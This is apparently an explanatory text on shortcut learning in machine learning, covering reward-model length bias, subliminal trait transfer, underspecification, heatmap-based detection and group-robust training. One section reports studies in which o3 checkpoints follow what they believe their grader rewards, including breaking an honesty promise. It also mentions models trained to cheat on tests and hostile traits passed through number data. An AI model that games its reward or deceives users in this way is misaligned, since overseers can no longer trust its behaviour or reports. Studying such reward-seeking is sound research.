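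A correlation like this doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a longer answer may be more helpful. The RM-Bench benchmark avoids this problem by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and varying the style of each. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, both answers have the same style in normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives these results for one reward model with and without a correction aimed only at length. Guessing would score 50%.

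| Reward model | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Corrected for length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

When both answers had the same style, the ordinary model could tell correct from incorrect fairly well. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, the model did worse than guessing, so style often outweighed correctness. The correction changed the normal score by only about three points but reversed the order of the other two, which suggests that length, or something closely tied to it, caused most of the preference for elaborate answers. This was a single training run, but according to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models scored close to guessing on the hard pairs in RM-Bench.

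A reward can also come to favor longer answers without any human choices. Some developers score answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required something to be present. Longer answers to the same question met more of these criteria. Criteria that required something to be absent showed no such link with length, but they carried too little weight to offset the others.

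The bias is hard to remove because people sometimes want longer answers. The same work describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters preferred the longer answer. It also argues that reward models rely on several correlated surface features. If developers penalise only length, training can shift to a related feature, such as agreeing with the user or sounding confident.

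### Models that side with the grader

A language model that writes long answers because they score well need not represent the scoring process. But a sufficiently capable model may learn to work out what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. The model could then follow either of two cues: what the grader will reward, which is the incidental cue, or what users and developers want, which is the intended one. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

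Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

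The researchers chose to train on documents rather than state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may not treat such a statement as true, or may detect that it is a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

The main experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

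| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the late version did what the documents said the grader rewarded, so the results don't show a simple preference for dishonesty. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred a finished task, it nearly always kept its promise. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke promises before it saw any documents, which fits the idea that it already expected a reward for finishing.

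The researchers' other experiments make it less likely that later versions are simply better at absorbing documents. They taught the models that different authorities preferred different coding habits, such as a particular kind of quotation mark, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The tendency to follow the grader over users or developers rose during training. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, there was little or no change. A general improvement at absorbing documents should have appeared in those cases too.

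Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Information about the grader's preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points. In versions trained to cheat on tests for reward, the shift was 86 points. The researchers didn't train these versions themselves, so the comparison is a reasonable check that their method detects what it is meant to.

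These results come from unfinished models, so we can't infer from them how often the released o3 sided with a grader. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one family of models, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning of this kind always produces reward-seeking.

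### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Adding variety worked in CoinRun because it broke the link between the coin and the end of the level. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets a high reward in every training environment.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy mathematical model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it was very rare at the start.

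An invented example shows how this could happen. A model trains for 2,000 rounds, and its odds of using a strategy double with every 100 rounds in which that strategy earns reward. One strategy, working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in every environment but starts with odds of only one in a million. Each environment also has its own trick, which starts with odds of one in a hundred.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Final odds of each local trick | Final odds of working out what the grader wants |
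|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | about 10 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 to 50 | about 1 to 1 |

The general strategy gets 20 doublings in both cases. With two environments, each local trick gets ten doublings, and the general strategy ends up a tenth as likely as the local trick. With 20 environments, each local trick gets only one doubling, and the general strategy ends up about fifty times as likely.

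The same arithmetic would favour any strategy that works everywhere, including an honest attempt to do what the user asks. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns to pursue the intended goal or the grader's approval. That depends on which is more common at the start and on whether the grader ever rewards something its designers did not want. When it does, a reward-seeker scores higher than a model with the intended goal, so a mistake in the reward can teach a model the wrong goal.

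Most arguments about which traits become more common during reinforcement learning are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for testing them with measurements. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on different models and training set-ups.

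### Traits passed on through numbers

Developers also train language models on text that other models have written, usually after filtering out anything unwanted. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from such text even when the text has no visible connection to the trait.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed any answer that was not purely a list of numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student, GPT-4.1 nano, answered "owl" 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% after it. The trait could also affect the style of the replies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*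 (2026) gives the example of a student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training on data from a teacher obsessed with cats.

In a control experiment, training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had little effect on the student's preferences, so number training in general did not make it favour owls. Putting the owl-favouring teacher's numbers in the student's prompt, without any training, did not transmit the trait, so the numbers don't seem to contain a message that the model can read. The effect also mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, and according to Cloud and colleagues they started from the same weights.

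A teacher can also pass on harmful traits. The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become hostile to people after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students trained on other numbers.

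Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher takes a small step of training, d, towards the trait. On any input at all, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to match those outputs, its weights change by

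s = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two steps together:

d · s = η |Jd|²

This can't be negative for any input, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Since d reduced the teacher's loss on the trait, s will also reduce the student's loss on it or leave it unchanged.

A model with two weights can show the effect. Its output for numbers is w₁ + w₂, its preference for owls is w₁, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises w₁ to 0.1, which also raises its output for numbers to 0.1. A student trained to match this output raises both weights equally, to 0.05, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls from data about numbers alone. If the student's output for numbers were w₂ − w₁ instead, matching the teacher's output would lower w₁ to −0.05 and reduce the student's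 preference for owls. In a large network, the starting weights determine which outputs move together in this way, so a student with different starting weights would not be expected to acquire the trait.

The cue in the numbers is unusual because only a model that shares the teacher's starting weights can pick up the liking for owls from it, whereas any network that trains on X-rays can learn the traces a hospital leaves in them. A person who inspected the numbers would find nothing to remove.

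The theorem covers one small training step and a student that imitates the teacher's exact outputs. In the experiments, the student trained for many steps on sampled numbers, some of them filtered. Cloud and colleagues showed that the effect can survive longer training in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They trained a student on images of random noise to match only some extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. The student then recognised more than half of the real digits, provided it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

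Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in another small open model, Gemma 3 4B, but reported that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. They traced most of the transfer to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have continued the text differently.

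*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. If that explanation is right, developers could limit the transfer by fine-tuning in another way. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, so it doesn't establish whether LoRA caused the effect in the GPT experiments. The small digit network showed the effect without LoRA, so LoRA can't be necessary in every network. The theorem doesn't settle the question for language models, because it gives the direction of the student's step but doesn't guarantee that the effect will be large enough to notice.

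## Why ordinary tests miss the problem, and how it is found

A student model that has picked up a liking for owls from lists of numbers can still do well on a test made of similar lists. Ordinary tests miss other shortcuts too, because a test set held back at random contains the same incidental cues as the training data. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that even with unlimited data, the rule with the lowest possible loss on one data source can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another.

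### Equal scores, different rules

A test score also doesn't show which of several rules a model has learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently from one another on other data.

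One of their illustrations is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 per day, and it is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. Someone who fits the model to the early weeks could end up with either forecast, depending on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

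To see whether neural networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers then tested all 50 on pictures held back from training and on altered versions of those pictures.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
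|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on pixelated ones, though 50 copies are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Much larger networks, first trained on another huge collection of pictures, did better on the altered pictures, but their scores still varied far more on these than on ordinary ones.

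A second experiment comes closer than pixelation to testing for a particular shortcut. It used 100 versions of the language model BERT that again differed only in their random seeds. The versions rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these comparisons and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Some versions therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, even though their test scores were almost the same.

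The situation is different when the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. If surgical ink reflects a doctor's suspicion, any model that fits the training data as well as possible will use the ink, and training another copy won't help. But when different rules fit the data equally well, a developer can train several copies and keep the one that does best on a more demanding test, without necessarily losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

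### When the better model is worse for most patients

Testing in a new setting is more demanding, but the average score there can also mislead. Researchers compared many models and found that those more accurate in the old setting were usually more accurate in the new one too. People often took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

An average score can hide the problem. In an invented example, two models are tested on 1,000 patients at a new hospital. Model A, which did better at the old hospital, gets 70% right in a group of 600 patients and 95% right among the other 400, for a total of 800 correct answers. Model B gets 75% and 70% right in the same two groups, for a total of 730. Model A has the higher average even though it is worse for the group of 600, who are most of the patients.

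Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in widely used test collections. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each collection and recorded which new examples each model got right. An algorithm then searched for a subset of those examples on which models that had done better in the old setting tended to do worse.

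For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell images with any abnormal finding from those with none, then tested them on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of these images it was −0.60, so the positive trend must have come from the remaining 23%. The table gives the largest subset in each collection for which they report a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

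| New data | Examples | Subset with the reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments mentioning other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Photographs of objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue slides from a second new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
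| Wildlife pictures from a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

An algorithm that can choose among so many subsets might find a reversed trend by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some of the models and measured the correlations on others. The reversal also appeared when the two sets of models had entirely different designs, although its strength changed. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the algorithm was not just selecting difficult images.

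These checks make it likely that the subsets are real, but the cause is less certain. The selected X-rays had a somewhat higher rate of one category of lung-lining disease (68%, against 61% in the full set), but this doesn't identify a cue. A systematic difference in how the hospitals label their images might produce a similar pattern. Models that handle both pictures and text showed no reversal when tested without further training. However, Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling these models robust, because either both settings were new to them or they had already trained on the public images from both.

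In the MIT article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The range matches the subsets in the table, but the statement is stronger than the correlations support. A correlation of −0.60 means that better models tended to do worse on those images, but the best model need not have been the worst.

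A hospital also can't count on a model to report low confidence for the patients it gets wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that many programs for detecting unfamiliar inputs fail when a strong shortcut is present, because the model still assigns high confidence to its wrong answer.

### Dividing an answer among the pixels

An external test such as the one on the Indiana X-rays can show that a model fails, but it doesn't identify the cue. For that, developers often use a heatmap, such as the saliency map that exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. One way to make a heatmap is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's score for an answer and divides it among the units in the layer below, then among the units below those, until it reaches the pixels. At each step,

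relevance of unit i = sum over units j of (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j) × relevance of j

where the units j are in the layer above i.

Suppose a small network gives a picture a score of 10 for "horse", of which 8 comes from hidden unit A and 2 from hidden unit B. Unit A received a contribution of 3 from the bottom corner of the picture and 1 from the rest, so the corner gets three-quarters of A's relevance, or 6, and the rest gets 2. Unit B received 1 from the corner and 3 from the rest, so the corner gets 0.5 and the rest gets 1.5. In total, the corner has a relevance of 6.5 and the rest has 3.5, which add up to the original 10. The heatmap will show that the network relied mostly on the corner.

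*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case much like this. The researchers compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. Both recognised horses well. The heatmaps for one of them, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Those for the other, an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source.

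Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". The collection had been public for years, but people rarely look through thousands of pictures one by one, and the tags had gone unnoticed.

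The tags can mislead newer systems too. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a neural network to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted the tags. They also highlighted bars, grids and fences, because many of the horses were jumping over obstacles or standing in enclosures.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

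Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups.

1. It computes a heatmap for every picture of interest.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. It compares them and groups those that resemble each other, using a method called spectral clustering.
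4. It looks for a large jump in a series of numbers called eigenvalues, which the clustering produces. A large jump indicates well-separated groups, and a person inspects those.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other surroundings in another. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

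SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had passed the test with the horse tags. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders. Aeroplane pictures usually have plain blue sky at the edges, which made their padding unusually uniform, and the network had learned to treat uniform padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the borders differently had a strong effect on its output. The researchers had introduced this cue themselves when preparing the data, and had earlier missed it when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

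### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusion from an explanation. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, then showed some of its answers to graduate students who had studied machine learning. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it was using to tell the animals apart.

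The explanations came from LIME, a method that works on any classifier because it needs only the inputs and outputs. LIME makes many copies of an input with different parts missing, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For the wolf pictures, it highlighted the snow. Fewer than half of the students mentioned snow before they saw the explanations, and almost all did afterwards. Their trust in the classifier also fell.

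The experiment was a favourable case, since snow is easy to see and easy to recognise as irrelevant to the species.

LIME can also be used on text. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME removed words and measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. This revealed a quirk of the dataset that made the task much easier than it would be elsewhere.

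### Editing the suspected cue

A heatmap can suggest that a model relies on a cue, but changing the cue and nothing else is a stronger test. Adding the tag to the Ferrari, marking the skin beside the moles with ink, and swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays were all tests of this kind.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a score based on this idea. The score is the percentage of inputs that switch to the class associated with the cue when the cue is added, counting only inputs that lack the cue and that the model doesn't already assign to that class. In the ink experiment, the network correctly classified 90 moles as harmless without ink, and at least 41 of them became false positives with ink, so the score would be at least 46%.

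Editing is harder with text, because removing a word can change the meaning and with it the correct answer. *UNMASK* uses language models to automate the editing. In its main test, a classifier had to decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the training data, the word "never" was associated with contradiction, presumably because using it is an easy way to write one.

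In UNMASK, a language model first reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. After testing on examples whose label contradicts the pattern, UNMASK has a language model rewrite some texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a different language model checks the rewrites. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if removing it reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

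This confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that had passed the statistical tests, and that RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more extensive initial training, relied on six. Even a very strong association in the data did not guarantee that a model would use it. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model depended on this pattern.

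UNMASK also tried the method on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" go with negative reviews for a good reason. It could test 13 patterns and confirmed none of them as shortcuts. This is reassuring because a detector that treated every informative word as a shortcut would be useless.

The edits don't always preserve the correct answer; in a check of 100 accepted rewritings, 94 did. A rewriting can also change other features of the text, and when several patterns occur together, UNMASK usually removes more than one at once. The measured effect may therefore overstate the importance of any one pattern. UNMASK also can't detect shortcuts such as topic or style, which are hard to express as a simple rule.

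### Testing by group

Once developers know a cue, they can measure how much damage it does by scoring the model separately on each group of examples. *UNMASK* gives an example from Civil Comments, with 16 groups formed from eight identities and two labels, toxic or not. An ordinary BERT classifier got 92.6% of the comments right on average but only 59.0% in its worst group. Most of the patterns *UNMASK* found in these data without using identity labels contained words for groups of people, but they missed two of the eight identities, "male" and "female".

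A test result for one trained model may not apply to another. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. For one skin type, accuracy varied between copies by more than the small number of pictures would easily explain, though the researchers call this evidence exploratory. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to test its accuracy on each group again.

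Tests can also mislead when a group has few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes cases with only two minority examples for choosing between models. A model that guesses between two answers has a one in four chance of getting both examples right. If a developer tries 20 such models, and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. In the study's experiments, the scores used to choose corrected models were considerably higher than those models' scores on the final test, and sometimes favoured the wrong settings.

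Developers may not know which examples belong to the minority. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds likely ones by changing each training input in a fixed way and checking whether the finished model changes its answer. The idea is that the model classifies most majority examples by the shared shortcut but has memorised the exceptions one by one, and memorised answers change more easily. On Waterbirds, rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels instead gave 85.8%. The method seems to find much of the minority, at least in a dataset with one strong cue.

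### A test for medical shortcuts

Editing and group tests are harder to interpret when a feature is partly a legitimate cue. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a medical model's use of age may be legitimate. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) ask whether making a model encode more or less information about age changes its unfairness, meaning how much its error rates differ with the patient's age.

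Brown and colleagues gave a chest X-ray network a second output that predicted age. Ordinary training on both tasks makes the network's shared layers encode age more strongly. If developers reverse the sign of the weight changes that come from the age task, training removes information about age instead. They trained 125 versions of the network, five at each of 25 strengths of this effect. They then measured how well each version's internal features predicted age and how unfair its diagnoses were.

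They did this for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using the original data and two altered versions. A positive correlation in the last column means the networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUC for effusion | Correlation between encoding age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.22 |
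| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.67 |
| Balanced by age | removed | 0.883 | −0.12 |

The test detected the association the researchers had strengthened, and the correlation in the balanced data was small enough to be due to chance. The AUC was highest for the biased data, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have preferred the networks with the strongest shortcut.

The experiment also shows why it isn't enough to find that a model encodes age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

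On another collection, the test showed that a network for detecting enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut. Some versions that encoded race less were fairer and just as accurate. A skin classifier was worse at recognising acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between this gap and how strongly the classifier encoded age, and concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the correlation was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the two results fell on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

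Many other detection tools only measure what a model encodes, and some raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared 13 detectors that work on a model's internal features. Three of them always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 detectors used on artificial data to agree removed the false alarms. Since those three always raised an alarm and four others never did, the rule in effect required four of the remaining five to agree, which is stricter than a bare majority.

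### Cues that nobody suspects

The most serious doubt about explanations is whether they help people who don't already know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To imitate this situation, they trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs after adding a cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. They kept models that switched to that class more than 85% of the time when the cue was added, and compared them with models that rarely did.

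Researchers tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept methods measure how much a model depends on a feature the user names, and training-point rankings list the training examples that most affected an answer. When the researchers knew the cue and it was easy to see, heatmaps and concept methods could detect it. These methods were less effective when the cue was a blurred background. When the researchers used only pictures without the cue, as someone unaware of it might, none of the methods could reliably tell the faulty models from the sound ones. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a tag that the model didn't use.

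In a further study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged whether a dog classifier was fit for use. None of the three methods effectively helped people who had not been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues.

The study's test on pictures without the cue is a hard one, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't there. In the horse collection, anyone who looked through enough heatmaps would eventually have found the tags. But the study with people is harder to dismiss, and it fits the aeroplane case, where experts examined heatmaps by hand and missed the padding.

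Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without for each of three cues, then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations alone. In tests on new models, using simple pictures of shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps, it did well even on pictures without the cue, provided they belonged to the class associated with that cue.

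This answers part of the objection, since the faulty models' explanations did differ. But Cardozo and colleagues needed many models with a known shortcut to train their classifier, and the engineer with the knee X-rays doesn't have them. SpRAy comes closer to a practical answer because it found the aeroplane padding without anyone specifying the shortcut in advance, although a person still had to recognise what the group of heatmaps meant.

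Newer tools have not removed the difficulty. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into many features that people may be able to interpret one by one. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, these tools can help uncover mislabelled examples and dataset defects, and they have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but they often fail on data that differ from the training data.

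## How the problem is prevented and corrected

Most tools for finding a shortcut work best when the developer already suspects the cue. But collecting data in random order can stop an association from forming even if nobody has thought of the cue.

### Breaking the association in the data

Thomas Dietterich's students photographed their insects one box at a time, which tied each class to particular days. Suppose they had 100 vials of each class and ten days. Drawing the vials at random would have given each day about ten vials of any given class, with a standard deviation of three. By chance, one day's bubbles would still have appeared slightly more often with some classes than others. Scheduling exactly ten vials of every class each day would have removed that imbalance, and randomizing the order within each day would have spread any changes between morning and evening across the classes.

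The main drawback of randomising is the extra labour. The students would have had to fetch vials from many boxes, with more chances to mix up the labels. Randomising also can't change how existing data, such as web pages or old hospital records, was collected, and it doesn't affect associations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. A hospital also couldn't deny intensive care to randomly chosen asthmatics to get cleaner records for a pneumonia model.

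Developers can change how much each example in an existing dataset counts. In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, each class has 475 animals on the expected ground and 25 on the other. Balancing keeps 25 photographs from each of the four groups, 100 in all, so the ground no longer predicts the animal. Reweighting also breaks the association, but it keeps all 1,000 photographs and counts each minority photograph 19 times in the loss (475/25).

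Balancing throws away 900 photographs that would have helped the model learn the shapes of cows and camels. Reweighting keeps them, but 50 photographs then carry half of the total weight. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision by the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,900² / (950 × 1² + 50 × 19²) = 190

The weighted average loss is therefore only about as precise as an average over 190 equally weighted photographs. One mislabelled cow on sand does as much damage as 19 mislabelled cows on grass. A large network can also memorise the 50 heavily weighted photographs, after which the weights have little effect.

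Both methods require someone to record the ground in every photograph. Equalising only the number of photographs in each class doesn't require this, and *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites work suggesting that doing so before ordinary training can make a model more reliable across groups. It would change nothing here, because the collection already has as many cows as camels. Photographing more cows on sand would avoid the waste of balancing, but if only 5% of cows stand on sand, a photographer who came across cows at random would have to see about 9,000 of them to find the missing 450.

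### Training for the worst group

Reweighting fixes the importance of each group in advance, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts it during training. Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

If we measure loss by error rate in the cow example, ordinary training would select the rule based only on the ground, because its average error is lower. Group DRO would select the rule based on shape, which was right 90% of the time in every group.

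*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a practical way to train large networks for this objective. The method gives each group an importance factor. At every step, it measures each group's loss, raises the factors of groups with a high loss, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total. A group with a high loss therefore counts for more and more in training until its loss falls.

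At first this made a clear difference only on Waterbirds. The networks fitted every training example, so the loss was close to zero in all groups, which left no worst group to improve. The method worked much better when the researchers kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly, by penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction".

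| Dataset | Ordinary training, full length | Group DRO, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Stopping early did not help ordinary training, so the improvement came from the combination. The combination lowered average accuracy by between one and four percentage points compared with ordinary training at full length.

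Small groups remain a problem because a network can do well on them in training and still fail on new cases. In one Waterbirds experiment, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 1, the loss would rise by 0.20 for the group of 25 cows on sand and by about 0.05 for the group of 475 cows on grass, so training would give more weight to the small group.

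Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has defined. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 15% in three groups, and nobody has identified the third. Group DRO would favor a model with error rates of 15%, 15% and 40%, because the highest error rate among the identified groups falls from 20% to 15%. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that there is always some group for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups or some solution that is optimal for them does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The theorem doesn't imply that omitting a group always harms it.

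### Using a trial model's mistakes

Recording the group of every training example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) looks for the minority in a model's own mistakes instead.

1. Train a trial model in the ordinary way, with enough restraint that it doesn't memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a final model that counts each of those examples λ times.

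The final model minimises

λ × (total loss on the trial model's mistakes) + (total loss on all other examples)

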